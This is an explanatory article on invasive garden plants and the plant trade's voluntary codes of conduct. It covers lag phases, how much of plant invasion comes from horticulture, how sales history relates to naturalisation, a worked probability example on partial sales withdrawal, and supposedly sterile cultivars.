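# Invasive Garden Plants and the Plant Trade's Voluntary Codes of Conduct

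## What makes a garden plant invasive, and who sells it?

Invasive garden plants are species that people brought to a region for ornament and that later spread beyond gardens and did harm. They include trees, shrubs, climbers, grasses and pond plants, and the ornamental plant trade has brought more of them into new regions than any other route. Governments have responded with import controls and with laws against selling particular species. The trade, working with botanic gardens and conservation bodies, has relied mostly on voluntary codes of conduct, under which nurseries agree to stop selling plants that cause trouble. The main American code came out of a workshop at the Missouri Botanical Garden in St. Louis in December 2001. The main European code is the Council of Europe's *Code of Conduct on Horticulture and Invasive Alien Plants* (2011), written by Vernon Heywood and Sarah Brunel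 and first published in 2009.

### From import to harm

*Rhododendron ponticum*, an evergreen shrub, reached Britain as an ornamental around 1763, probably from Spain. This made it an alien plant, one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. Many alien plants survive only as long as somebody tends them. Others, which botanists call casual, occasionally appear outside gardens but cannot sustain a population. The rhododendron became naturalised, meaning that it formed wild populations that persisted without replanting. It then spread and displaced native species, which made it invasive, the term for a naturalised plant that spreads and does harm.

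According to the Council of Europe code, the shrub affects 52,000 hectares of Britain, including more than 30,000 in nature reserves. Landowners and managers who answered a survey had treated 1,275 hectares in 2001 at a cost of £670,924, or about £526 a hectare. The economists behind the survey thought the best level of control would be far higher. Later research suggests that the shrub now in British woods is at least partly a hybrid, formed in Britain with an American species and others.

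Ecologists call the delay between a plant's arrival and its invasion the lag phase. Heywood and Brunel cite an average of 147 years, apparently for woody plants only, with 170 for trees and 131 for shrubs. Canada goldenrod came to Europe as an ornamental in the 18th century and became invasive about 100 years later, according to *The Ecological Risks and Invasive Potential of Introduced Ornamental Plants in China* (2025). Herbaceous plants can have much shorter lags. *Eupatorium adenophorum* spread rapidly across southern China after only 20 years. A shrub that a nursery has sold for decades without complaint may therefore still become invasive.

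People in this field use the word "invasive" inconsistently, partly because a plant can be invasive in one place and harmless in another. Niemiera and Von Holle (2010) point out that Scotch broom has overrun roadsides in the Pacific Northwest but has not been invasive in the Mid-Atlantic states. Researchers also define the word differently. Conser, Seebacher and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*, apply it to introduced plants that escape cultivation and become dominant or cause harm in natural areas. Dawes, Bufford and Hulme (2025), in *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization*, count only naturalised species that New Zealand's Department of Conservation formally lists as environmental weeds. Here, a "listed plant" is a species that appears as invasive on some official, scientific or industry list,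 whether or not the law forbids its sale.

### How many plants get that far

Very few ornamental plants become invasive. Conser and colleagues report that the nursery and landscape industry has introduced over 50,000 ornamental species to the United States and that between 0.1% and 1% of them became invasive, or roughly 50 to 500 species. Both figures come from older literature, and the tenfold range is only a rough guide.

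Naturalisation is much more common than that range might suggest. Kinlock, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Naturalization of ornamental plants in the United States depends on cultivation*, studied the plants offered in 319 American nursery catalogues, seed catalogues and newspaper advertisements from 1719 to 1946. Of 3,949 non-native ornamentals, 1,603 (40.6%) have naturalised somewhere in the 48 contiguous states. Other counts are lower. Pemberton and Liu (2007), in *Marketing time determines naturalization of horticultural plants in Florida*, found that 15% of the 1,908 non-native species in the old catalogues of a single Florida nursery had naturalised in that state. *An Extensive Alien Plant Inventory from the Inhabited Areas of Galapagos* (2010) puts the figure for ornamentals in the inhabited parts of the Galápagos at 14%. For cultivated plants in general, Hulme, Brundu and colleagues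 (2018), in *Integrating invasive species policies across ornamental horticulture supply chains*, report that the share that escapes is often less than 10%.

These percentages differ partly because they describe different groups of plants. A plant in a historic catalogue was sold commercially and has had most of a century to escape cultivation in any of 48 states. The 50,000 presumably include many species that hardly anyone planted.

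A rough calculation shows that the two American figures can both be right. The tens rule, a crude rule of thumb in invasion biology, holds that about one naturalised species in ten becomes invasive. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* (2011) treats the rule as partly an artefact of how long the plants have been present. Applied to the 1,603 naturalised ornamentals, it gives about 160 invasive ones. That is 4% of the catalogue plants, which is well above the range that Conser and colleagues report, but 0.3% of 50,000, which is within it.

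Estimates of the share of alien plant species that are invasive differ even more for China. *Alien, Naturalized and Invasive Plants in China* (2021) reports 1,686 alien species, of which 232, or 14%, are invasive. *The Ecological Risks and Invasive Potential of Introduced Ornamental Plants in China* reports 14,710 alien species, of which 403, or under 3%, are invasive. The smaller total appears to cover only plants growing outside cultivation, while the larger one probably also includes cultivated plants.

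### What the successful ones have in common

Invasive plants tend to resemble good garden plants. In the Council of Europe code, Heywood and Brunel list traits associated with invasiveness, including rapid growth, early flowering, heavy seeding, easy spread from cuttings or runners, and resistance to pests and disease, but they warn that no set of traits holds generally. Most of these traits appeal to gardeners, and even more to growers.

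Whether a plant has invaded other places is a more useful clue. The botanist Sarah Reichard compared 235 woody species that had invaded the United States with 114 that had not, although they had been available there since before 1930. She found that 54% of the invaders had also invaded other parts of the world. The non-invaders were much less likely to have done so or to have the other traits she examined, such as vegetative spread.

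A weed risk assessment is a scored questionnaire on a plant's traits and history, used to predict whether the plant will become invasive. The version that Conser and colleagues built for ornamentals has 19 questions worth up to 23 points. A record of invasion anywhere earns two points, and a record of invasion in a similar climate earns three more. Most other questions, such as whether the plant sets more than 1,000 viable seeds a year, are worth one point. A plant with fewer than 11 points passes, one with 11 to 13 needs further study, and one with more than 13 fails. The team tested the questionnaire on more than 90 plants whose behaviour in California was already known. No invader passed and no harmless plant failed, though five plants scored in the middle range.

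That result probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the team chose the cut-offs after plotting the scores of the same plants, and species with a bad record abroad are easy to classify. In New Zealand, Dawes and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting outcomes mainly from horticultural traits and from how often nurseries had offered each species. Their model predicted naturalisation better than invasion, which it predicted poorly. They suspect that whether a naturalised plant becomes invasive depends more on the habitat it lands in than on the plant itself.

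### Ways out of a garden

Most of the physical routes out of a garden don't involve the gardener. Wind, water, birds and other animals carry seed. Some plants also spread without seed, when their roots creep under a fence and send up suckers, or when a broken piece of stem or root takes hold and grows. Pond plants spread especially well this way. *Crassula helmsii*, from Australasia, and floating pennywort (*Hydrocotyle ranunculoides*), from North America, have both escaped from water gardens or aquaria in Europe. The Council of Europe code cites a 1999 estimate of £250,000 to £300,000 a year for treating all the pennywort in the United Kingdom with herbicide, and about £3 million for adequate control of the crassula.

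People spread garden plants by tipping garden waste in the countryside, where it may root, and by emptying aquaria into ponds. Compost heaps often contain viable seed, and seed and fragments also travel in soil, on machinery and on shoes. All these routes add to what ecologists call propagule pressure, which is the number of seeds, fragments or plants that reach a place and how often they arrive.

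Some people deliberately plant garden species in the wild, where these species establish and spread more often than those that escape from cultivation. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (2011) reports that 45.1% of deliberately released species had naturalised and 20.4% had become invasive, compared with 25.9% and 7.7% of species that escaped from cultivation. Release may not explain the whole gap, since people who plant a species in open country are likely to pick one that can survive there.

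A nursery has little control over a plant's spread after selling it, so it can mainly influence that spread through decisions made before the sale. Hulme and colleagues note that even after a country bans the sale of a species, existing plantings keep shedding seed and adding to compost heaps.

### Who decides what is on sale

The chain from importer to garden has many links, and at each of them somebody chooses.

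| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Importers | Which species enter the country |
| Breeders and propagation nurseries | Which plants to develop and multiply |
| Growers | Which plants to raise to saleable size, and how many |
| Wholesalers | Which plants to offer to shops and landscapers |
| Garden centres, hardware stores, specialist nurseries | What stands on the shelf and what the label tells the buyer |
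| Online sellers | What a buyer can order from a distance, sometimes from abroad |
| Landscape architects and contractors | What goes into a client's grounds |
| Councils, highway authorities and other public buyers | What grows in parks, on verges and on restored land |
| Gardeners | What to buy, and where the surplus goes |

One business may do several of the jobs in the table. Hulme and colleagues give the example of botanic gardens, which import new plants, often breed them and also sell to the public. Plants have also escaped from botanic gardens. Oxford ragwort, a hybrid of two Sicilian species, first grew in the University of Oxford's botanic garden in the early 18th century, escaped into the city after some years and later spread along the railway.

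The general public buys most ornamental plants, but chooses from a range that importers, breeders and growers decided on years earlier. Public bodies buy a relatively small share, often specialist stock such as native species, although a parks department can plant one species on a larger scale than any gardener can.

Alien species make up as much as 80% of the stock in American nurseries and up to 90% of nursery revenue, according to surveys that Hulme and colleagues cite. European gardens hold about 17,000 kinds of plant, of which 12,000 are species and the rest subspecies, varieties and hybrids.

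Breeders keep adding cultivars, which are varieties selected or bred for particular traits and sold under their own names. North America had 29,000 in 1987 and 105,000 in 2008, according to Conser and colleagues. A cultivar may be safer than its parent species, but any such claim needs checking. In the south of France, people recommended the butterfly bush 'Lochinch' as a sterile substitute for the highly invasive *Buddleja davidii*, until a horticulturist reported that it was seeding itself abundantly around his nursery.

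Hulme and colleagues collected figures on the size of the trade from government and industry sources dated 2014 to 2016. Annual sales of nursery stock were about $4.27 billion in the United States, $1.05 billion in the United Kingdom, $500 million in Australia and $430 million in Canada, all in US dollars. More than 2.6 billion plants entered the United States in 2005, according to the trade magazine Garden Center's *Study scrutinizes U.S. plant screening* (2008).

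### Where rules can act on the chain

Governments can control which plants people import or sell with either a prohibited list, which bans only the plants it names, or a permitted list, which allows only the plants it names. Australia and New Zealand use permitted lists for imports and put any other species through a weed risk assessment first, while European countries have tended towards prohibited lists. In 2008, Garden Center reported that the United States' prohibited list blocked fewer than 100 non-parasitic plants and let other new plants straight in.

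Inside the border, the legal instrument is the sales ban, a law against selling named species within a territory. It affects breeders and growers as well as shops. A voluntary code is a written set of practices that businesses may adopt but are not legally required to follow. In Hulme and colleagues' scheme, codes mainly affect retailers and the outlets that supply landscapers, though the European code also addresses importers, landscape architects and municipal parks departments.

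Uptake and compliance both matter for judging whether a code works. Uptake is the share of businesses that know of a code, sign it or report following it. Compliance is whether a business does what a code or law requires, judged by its conduct rather than its statements. A garden centre that has signed a code but still stocks the plants it promised to drop counts towards uptake even though it does not comply.

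## How many plant invasions began in gardens?

A nursery code can prevent only the invasions that start with a plant somebody sells. Most published estimates put the ornamental share of invasive plants between a third and four fifths. The highest published figure, 93%, does not measure this share. In most places where botanists have traced how invasive plants arrived, ornamentals form the largest group, though not always a majority.

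### Growing in gardens and escaping from them

At least 75% of the plant species known to have naturalised somewhere in the world grow in domestic gardens, and at least 93% grow in botanic gardens, according to *The changing role of ornamental horticulture in alien plant invasions* (van Kleunen, Essl and colleagues, 2018). The paper compares a database of more than 13,000 naturalised species with two online databases of domestic garden plants and the plant lists of 1,144 botanical institutions. Both percentages are minimums because the garden lists are incomplete.

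The comparison shows only that the lists overlap. A species counts as a garden plant if anyone on the lists grows it anywhere, even if it reached a particular country in a sack of grain.

Botanic gardens also grow so many species that a large overlap with the naturalised species was likely. Their lists include 162,846 species, or 48% of the 337,137 known vascular plants, and they grow some of these for reasons other than decoration or within the plants' native range. The figure for domestic gardens is more informative, because these gardens hold only 21% of the world's flora (70,108 species) but 75% of the naturalised species. Roughly 14% of domestic garden species have naturalised somewhere, compared with about 1% of all other species.

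That large gap does not establish how the plants got out. The traits that gardeners favour would probably help a plant in the wild whatever route it took. People also introduced many plants for several purposes. They have planted black locust (*Robinia pseudoacacia*), a North American tree, for ornament, timber and nectar, and to stabilise soil. The tree of heaven (*Ailanthus altissima*) reached Italy through Padua's botanic garden in 1760, for ornament and silk production, according to *From Garden to Weed* (2026), a review of invasive ornamentals in Europe. Both trees count as garden plants, even where a wild population came from trees planted for another purpose.

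Van Kleunen and colleagues give two other reasons to think that gardens matter. Naturalised species that grow in gardens have naturalised in more regions than species with no record of cultivation. Among 450 invasive plants that the ecologist Philip Hulme examined in 2011, those more common in botanic gardens had invaded more regions. Both are correlations, and a plant that people find useful is likely to turn up in the gardens and fields of many countries. To measure escape from gardens, researchers have to find out how each species reached a region.

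### Estimates based on how plants arrived

The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO, 2009) estimated that 80% of Europe's invasive plants are ornamental. It published the figure alongside the results of a workshop on the draft European code, as a reason for acting urgently on the ornamental trade. It gave no source or method, so nobody can check which plants the estimate covers.

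Arianoutsou, Bazos and colleagues (2021) give a much better documented count in *Alien plants of Europe*. They used a European Commission catalogue of 6,250 alien plants growing wild in Europe, including subspecies and hybrids. They assigned a route of first introduction to 5,175 of them, or 83%, relying on expert judgement for 8%. The route for the other 1,075 is unknown. The most common route was escape from ornamental and horticultural activities, ahead of others such as deliberate release, contaminated seed and seeds carried on animals.

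This supports the claim that horticulture leads in Europe, but not the 80% figure. The catalogue includes casual plants as well as naturalised ones, and about half of its entries are native to another part of Europe.

Conser and colleagues report that estimates of the nursery industry's contribution to the invasive flora of the United States range from 34% to 83%. They also cite separate figures for woody plants and for two states. *Invasive plant species in the West Indies* classified invaders by how they arrived and what people had grown them for.

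| Region | Plants counted | Ornamental or horticultural share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Invasive plants, list not given | 80% | EPPO |
| Central Europe | 279 naturalised species | 37% (103 species) | *From Garden to Weed* |
| United States | Invasive plants, woody and herbaceous | 34% to 83% | Conser and colleagues |
| North America | 235 invasive woody species | 82% | Conser and colleagues |
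| Florida | Invasive plants | 47% | Conser and colleagues |
| California | 214 listed invasive plants | 28% or 47% | Conser and colleagues |
| West Indies | Invasive plants on nine islands | 51% | *Invasive plant species in the West Indies* |

California has two figures because Conser and colleagues' wording is ambiguous. They write that people intentionally introduced 60% of the 214 listed plants and that "47% of those plants" are landscape ornamentals. If "those plants" means the intentional introductions, ornamentals make up 28% of the list, or about 60 species. If it means the whole list, they make up 47%, or about 100 species.

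The Central European figure is the most recently published, but *From Garden to Weed* takes it from earlier work. The review still calls ornamental horticulture the dominant route for plant invasions in Europe. That can be true with a share of 37% if no other route brought as many species, but 37% is less than half of EPPO's estimate.

### Why the shares differ

Estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. The Czech study *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* covers 1,007 species that arrived after 1500, of which 599 (59%) escaped from cultivation. The study reports 43% because it divides by 1,389 pathway assignments, which count a species once for each route by which it arrived. Accidental contaminants of traded goods likewise account for 44% of species or 32% of assignments.

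"Escape from cultivation" covers farm crops, fodder plants and timber trees as well as garden plants. In the West Indies, 75% of invasive plants had escaped from cultivation, but only 51% were ornamentals. "Deliberate introduction" is just as broad. In *The United States Naturalized Flora*, Mack and Erneberg (2002) describe that flora as largely the product of deliberate introductions, which does not mean that most of it came from gardens.

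The share of plants that came from gardens can also change with the stage of invasion. Van Kleunen and colleagues report that in most regional studies, including one of Germany, more than half of the naturalised species were introduced for ornamental horticulture. According to figures cited in the Czech study, people deliberately introduced half of Germany's alien flora, and more than half of those plants arrived as ornamentals, so ornamentals make up between a quarter and a half of the country's alien plants. Both statements can be true if ornamentals naturalise more often than accidental arrivals, as escaped plants did in the Czech Republic.

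Most naturalised plants have no documented record of harm. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, classify only 6% of established alien plants as invasive. A percentage calculated across all naturalised plants therefore mainly describes plants that are not classified as invasive. In the Czech data, escapes make up a similar share of all pathway assignments (43%) and of those for invasive species (46%). The shares differ more for deliberate planting in the wild (7% and 19%) and for contaminants (32% and 23%).

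The American estimates probably vary in large part because they cover different types of plants. The 82% figure excludes grasses and herbaceous weeds, which are the plants most likely to arrive unnoticed in a shipment of something else.

A count of first introductions leaves out what the trade does afterwards. Arianoutsou and colleagues studied only how plants first entered Europe, and they warn that later spread within the continent also needs attention. Roy and colleagues note that some of the most problematic invaders arrive by several routes and more than once. According to *The commercial seed trade*, a history of the business in the United States, American seed catalogues at the end of the 19th century often listed dozens of exotic species, some of them already naturalised there. Merchants routinely offered water hyacinth (*Eichhornia crassipes*) and common barberry (*Berberis vulgaris*),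 both now considered noxious. A nursery code could therefore slow the spread of a plant that the nursery trade did not introduce.

### How the trade grew

Plant hunting was a recognised occupation in Europe by the mid-16th century, but the trade became global in the 18th and 19th centuries. Collectors worked for institutions such as Kew in London and the Jardin du Roi in Paris, and for clubs of enthusiasts. Almost 9,000 ornamental species had reached the British Isles by the 18th century, according to van Kleunen and colleagues. The fashion for landscape gardens then created demand for foreign trees, including black locust and the North American red oak, which have since naturalised in Europe.

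Botanic gardens distributed many of the new plants. Europe's first Canada goldenrod grew in Paris, and its first giant goldenrod grew in London. European powers also founded gardens in their colonies, including one in Calcutta in 1786, and used them to move useful plants around the world. In the 19th century, acclimatisation societies shipped European species to the colonies and exchanged plants between colonies, helped by government subsidies and free passage on cargo ships. Most societies dissolved within about 20 years as concern for native wildlife grew.

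In the United States, merchants were advertising ornamentals in printed circulars by 1800. Congress set aside $1,000 in 1839 for handling and distributing foreign seed, and in 1898 the Department of Agriculture opened an office of plant introduction. By the end of the Second World War, that office had brought in about 250,000 species and varieties, most of them for farming. The plant hunter Ernest Henry Wilson (1876–1930) introduced more than 2,000 Asian species to Europe and North America, including Amur honeysuckle and Callery pear, both now widely naturalised in North America.

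Some gardeners wanted their plants to go wild. In his influential book *The Wild Garden* (1870), William Robinson recommended naturalising hardy foreign plants to beautify British groves and shrubberies.

The wild flora changed as the trade grew. Van Kleunen and colleagues found that during the 19th century, first records of naturalised plants increased faster for species now grown in gardens than for species with no record of cultivation. In Europe, first records of plants from other continents kept rising between 1951 and 2010, mostly because ornamental and horticultural plants escaped, although botanists were also searching harder. The value of live-plant imports to Europe and North America rose steadily between 1995 and 2015, but trade statistics don't show how many of those plants were new species.

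### Plants that arrived by accident

In *Accidental introductions are an important source of invasive plants* (2013), Lehan, Murphy and colleagues searched the literature for the origins of 1,112 plants identified as invasive in the continental United States. Ornamentals were the main source. Contaminated seed was an important secondary source, and its importance may be growing. Accidental introductions accounted for 10 of the 89 invasive plants that arrived before 1850 (11%) and 20 of the 65 that arrived after 1900 (31%).

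This trend is based on 154 of the 1,112 plants, and the long lag phase of woody ornamentals could explain part of it. Many trees and shrubs that arrived after 1900 may not be on the list yet, while grasses and small herbs, the usual contaminants, tend to spread sooner. Even in the later group, 45 of the 65 plants were introduced deliberately.

Accidental arrivals matter too, however. In the Czech Republic, invasive species occupy similar numbers of map squares whichever way they arrived. Naturalised species that came as contaminants grow in an average of 8.6 types of semi-natural habitat, compared with 3.9 for species that came by other routes. The study's explanation is that contaminants go wherever the goods go, and that the traits that let them travel with goods also help them disperse afterwards.

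*Non-Native Flora of the Mediterranean Lesvos Island (East Aegean, Greece)* also found more invasive plants than expected among accidental arrivals (contaminants and stowaways), and fewer among deliberate introductions. The Czech Republic had the reverse pattern, so a plant's route alone is a poor guide to whether it will become invasive.

The nursery trade also moves plants by accident. *The first checklist of alien vascular plants of Kyrgyzstan* reports that *Erigeron lilacinus* reached the country in the 2010s as a weed among ornamental plants from nurseries. Botanists class it as a contaminant, although it came through the ornamental trade. A code that only listed species nurseries should stop selling would not have kept it out.

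### Where horticulture leads

The evidence that invasions began in gardens is strongest for trees and shrubs. Besides the 82% figure for North America, Lehan and colleagues found that people had deliberately introduced almost all of the invasive trees in the United States. On Lesvos, people deliberately introduced every alien tree and shrub. People introduced some of these trees and shrubs for timber or shelter, so the share introduced as ornamentals must be somewhat lower.

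*From Garden to Weed* calls the ornamental trade by far the most important route for water plants into Europe. Van Kleunen and colleagues think the growth of water gardening since the mid-20th century has probably driven the surge in invasive water plants, but they caution that solid data are hard to find.

Herbaceous plants have more mixed origins. Among alien plants in the Czech Republic, 75% of non-grass perennials escaped from cultivation, compared with 49% of non-grass annuals and 22% of grasses. Two thirds of all annuals arrived as contaminants, though some also came by other routes.

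Lehan and colleagues found that invasive plants in the eastern United States arrived mainly as ornamentals, while a high proportion of those in the western states arrived in contaminated seed. A nursery code could therefore address more of the problem in the east than in the west.

Most of the evidence comes from Europe and North America, but researchers have also identified horticulture as a strong driver of invasions in Argentina, Brazil, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. In a region without its own count, it is reasonable to expect ornamentals to be the largest group among invasive trees and shrubs, and probably among invasive water plants, but there is no basis for assuming that they make up 80% of all invasive plants there.

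## How does selling a plant lead to its escape?

Selling a plant makes its escape more likely for two reasons. Growers and gardeners favour plants that are hardy, fast-growing and easy to cultivate, and many of these also do well without a gardener. Sales also put the same species into many places over many years, which gives it more chances to start a wild population. There is good evidence that selling a plant makes it more likely to naturalise, but much weaker evidence that it makes the plant more likely to become invasive.

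### Choosing plants that grow easily

Guo, van Kleunen and colleagues (2019) studied how gardeners' choices relate to naturalisation in 3,794 species (*Domestic gardens play a dominant role in selecting alien species with adaptive strategies*). They scored each species on three strategies. Competitive plants grow large and fast where resources are plentiful, stress-tolerant plants endure poor conditions, and ruderal plants grow and seed quickly on disturbed ground. The team then checked which species people grow in gardens and which have naturalised anywhere in the world.

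Domestic gardens contained 94% of the 1,711 naturalised species but only about 50% of the 2,083 others. About 61% of the garden species had naturalised, compared with about 9% of the species not found in domestic gardens. Naturalised species make up 45% of the sample, so both rates are far higher than those for the world's flora, and the difference between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

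Guo and colleagues found that competitive species and ruderal species, which colonise disturbed ground, were more common in gardens and also naturalised more often. They used path analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's association with another runs through a third, and found that these plants spread partly because people grew them. Of the factors examined, cultivation in domestic gardens explained naturalisation best.

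Path analysis can't prove that gardening caused plants to naturalise, because researchers have to assume which variables influence which. Guo and colleagues conclude that gardens select species "predisposed to invade and naturalize", but they measured only naturalisation.

Garden awards, such as Britain's Award of Garden Merit, favour similar plants. According to van Kleunen and colleagues, winners generally have to perform consistently in different gardens and climates, grow easily and resist pests and disease.

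Plants that are easy to propagate are also cheap. *A century of ornamental plant trade reveals consistently lower prices for naturalised species* (2026) compares prices in New Zealand nursery catalogues from 1861 to 1992. Allowing for whether plants were woody or herbaceous, naturalised species cost NZ$4.72 less on average than species that had never naturalised, though the gap varied a lot between years and genera. The study's explanation, that low prices lead to higher sales, is plausible, but a plant that roots or germinates readily for a grower may also do so on a roadside, and prices alone can't separate the two effects.

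The traits that help a plant naturalise also depend on the landscape. In the American catalogue data, Kinlock and colleagues found that short-lived plants and plants that need full sun were more likely to naturalise in states where more forest had become pasture. Long-lived and shade-tolerant plants benefited more from high forest cover. A nursery that screened only for fast-growing weeds of open ground would miss some plants that can invade woodland.

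### Selling a species widely and for years

*The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) examines a random sample of 534 non-native ornamentals on sale in nineteenth-century Britain. Botanists had recorded 27% of them (roughly 144 species) growing outside cultivation, and 30% of those (roughly 43) had established lasting populations. The escaped species had been on sale more often than the others, both in the nineteenth century and at the time of the study.

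However, knowing how often a species was on sale did little or nothing to help predict which escaped plants established. Biological traits mattered more at that stage, and some had opposite effects at different stages. Annuals, for example, were more likely than other plants to escape but less likely to establish.

*A century of the ornamental plant trade and its impact on invasion success* (Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues, 2007) followed 506 ornamentals through British catalogues at 20-year intervals from 1885 to 1985. Frequent listing and cheap seed were more strongly related to a species' spread 20 years later than to its spread at the time of the listing. This makes it less likely that plants became popular because they had already escaped, but easy growth could still have made them both cheap and successful. The paper uses the term "invasion", but it compares the spreading plants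 with species not known outside cultivation, so its result mainly concerns escape.

Pemberton and Liu found that plants sold by a Florida nursery that naturalised had been on sale for an average of 15.5 years, compared with 6.8 years for those that did not. Of the plants the nursery sold for 30 years or more, 70% naturalised, compared with 15% of all the non-native plants it sold. The number of years on sale was the strongest predictor of naturalisation, ahead of native range and growth form. Yao (2009), in *Longer Marketing Time Increases the Risk of Naturalization by Horticultural Plants*, an article for the US Department of Agriculture, presents these findings as evidence about invasion too, but the 70% figure is for naturalisation.

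That figure probably overstates the effect of an extra year of sales. The catalogues run from 1886 to 1930, so a plant sold for 30 years was on the market by 1900 and has had longer to escape than one introduced in the 1920s. Nurseries also tend to drop plants that die in their customers' gardens, so a long run in the catalogues is partly a sign that the plant suits Florida.

The largest of these studies is *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* (Fertakos and Bradley, 2024). It covers 11,408 species that American nurseries sold between 1719 and 1978, according to *Under pressure*, a summary of the research. The number of places that sold a species predicted establishment better than the time since its introduction did. Species sold in eight or more locations were likely to have established. This threshold describes historical sales and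 does not mean that selling a species in fewer locations is safe, since one nursery can sell thousands of plants.

Kinlock and colleagues also found that the number of catalogues listing a species had a strong effect on whether it naturalised in a given state. Yet this number and the species' time in cultivation together explained only about 13% of the variation in naturalisation. Adding plant traits and land use raised this to between 14% and 19%. Other differences between species accounted for much more of the variation. The analysis left out climate and could not distinguish plants that escaped from a state's own gardens from plants that spread in from a neighbouring state.

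All these studies are observational, and catalogues record what nurseries offered, not how many plants they sold. The link between sales and escape is still convincing because it appears in several countries and has an obvious explanation. It is much less certain how many escapes a given cut in sales would prevent.

### From naturalisation to invasion

Fertakos and Bradley found that a species' sales history was a strong predictor of whether it established but a poor predictor of whether it became invasive, which they define as spreading and having negative impacts. *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands* reports that human land use, which probably reflects how often people introduced plants, was likewise strongly associated with establishment but not with invasion. Maximum monthly temperature showed the reverse pattern.

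The New Zealand data are less clear-cut. Dawes and colleagues counted how many of 29 nursery catalogues listed each of 956 species. The median was 2 catalogues for species that had not naturalised, 4.5 for naturalised species not listed as weeds, and 8 for invasive species, meaning those listed as weeds.

Even so, the study's model scored only 0.63 for invasion, compared with 0.80 for naturalisation, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting. Catalogue frequency also had a correlation of 0.93 with the span of years a species was on sale, and from 1925 onwards all the catalogues came from one large nursery. The study therefore can't show whether selling a plant in more places matters more than selling it for longer.

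Sales can increase the number of invasions even if they have no effect on what happens after naturalisation. A garden plant's chance of becoming invasive is its chance of naturalising multiplied by its chance of becoming invasive once naturalised. If wider sales double the chance of naturalising and change nothing else, they double the chance of invasion. *Under pressure* also concludes that more established species mean more species that could become invasive. The weak link between sales and invasion does limit how well sales records can predict which plants will do harm.

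### What happens when some nurseries stop selling

An invented example shows how the number of plantings affects the risk. Suppose each planting of a shrub has a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, of founding a wild population, and that each planting succeeds or fails independently of the others. A single planting fails with probability 0.995. All N plantings fail with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

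1 − (1 − 0.005)^N

| Plantings (N) | Chance of at least one wild population | Average number of wild populations founded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 500 | 91.8% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05 |

If the nurseries that make half the sales stop selling the shrub, and none of their customers buy it elsewhere, plantings fall from 1,000 to 500, but the chance of an escape falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Plantings would have to fall by 86%, to about 138, to bring that chance down to 50%. A code that only half the trade follows may therefore do little to stop a popular plant from escaping somewhere.

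Partial withdrawal looks better if the aim is fewer wild populations, since halving the plantings halves the average number of populations they start. Having fewer populations matters most when each stays small or when land managers are trying to remove them. It helps less if a single remaining population can spread across a whole region.

A partial cut in sales also works better for a plant that rarely escapes. If each planting has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the risk of at least one escape is 9.5% with 1,000 plantings and 4.9% with 500, so halving sales nearly halves the risk. The same is true of a plant that few people have bought yet. Nurseries can therefore achieve more by dropping a risky plant early than by waiting until it is widely planted.

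Real plantings in one region share a climate, so their outcomes are not independent. If the region is too cold for the shrub, they all fail. Suppose the region has a 50% chance of being unsuitable, and each planting in a suitable region succeeds with probability 0.01. The average probability of success is still 0.005, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 plantings succeeds is now 50%, compared with 99.3% if they were independent. Cutting the number of plantings to 500 barely changes that chance.

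Plantings can also make one another more likely to escape. A tree that needs pollen from a different tree may produce no seed when it grows alone but a lot when others of its species grow nearby. Planting fewer trees of such a species could prevent more escapes than the formula predicts.

The example also assumes that every planting is equally likely to start a wild population, although a shrub beside a wood is more likely to do so than one in a paved courtyard. The effect of lost sales therefore depends on where the plants would have been planted as well as how many there were. And N includes plants already in the ground, which a nursery can't withdraw.

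### Why escapes can take decades

The lags of more than a century between planting and escape reported for European trees and shrubs come from comparing old planting lists with later records of wild plants. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, argues that such methods can overstate the delay, because decades may pass between published floras and botanists seldom search systematically for the first escapes.

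Daehler used unusually detailed records from Hawai'i. Starting in 1919, Harold Lyon had hundreds of introduced species planted in a valley near Honolulu to find trees that could restore damaged watersheds. He and his grounds manager reported every year from 1921 to 1950 on which species were escaping. Of the plants introduced there, 23 later became pests. The 21 woody species began to spread after an average of 14 years, and the two herbaceous species after five. The longest delay was 22 years, although the records covered 89 years.

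Daehler's data don't fully support his conclusion that all the invaders began to spread within a few years of maturity. *Ardisia elliptica*, a shrub that can reproduce after two or three years, was first recorded as an escape 18 years after planting. Eleven of the 23 species were first recorded as escapes between 1937 and 1939, so the dates may partly reflect when people looked hardest.

The site also made escape easy. Lyon planted in recovering vegetation close to natural habitat, in a climate where plants can grow all year. Escape is harder for a shrub in a city garden in northern Europe.

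*Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times than other naturalized ornamental species* (2025) reports an intermediate figure for New Zealand, where ornamentals naturalised on average 60 years after their first listing in a nursery catalogue. This average covers only the 340 of 1,395 catalogued ornamentals that had naturalised by 2020, so it will probably rise as more do. Plants that invaded natural areas took less time to naturalise than the others, and differences in how often nurseries listed them did not explain this.

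Some delays are real and not the result of poor records. Trees need years to mature. A plant may produce no seed until a suitable pollinator arrives, or may fail to survive outside gardens until the climate warms. Small populations are easy to overlook even when they are growing steadily. Ten wild plants that double in number every five years become 160 after 20 years and more than 10,000 after 50.

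Ecologists use the term invasion debt for future invasions by plants that people have already introduced. New Zealand has restricted imports of new ornamental species only within the last 30 years, which is half the average lag before a plant escapes there. Many plants now in its gardens may therefore still escape, even if nobody imports another species. The lag also means that if a nursery stops selling a shrub today, the number of plants growing wild may not fall for decades.

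### Why "sterile" cultivars can still spread

A cultivar that produced no seed would let nurseries keep selling a popular plant with less risk of escape. But Van Kleunen and colleagues report that efforts to breed non-invasive cultivars are still rare. Some supposedly sterile cultivars, including the butterfly bush 'Lochinch', have also turned out to set seed.

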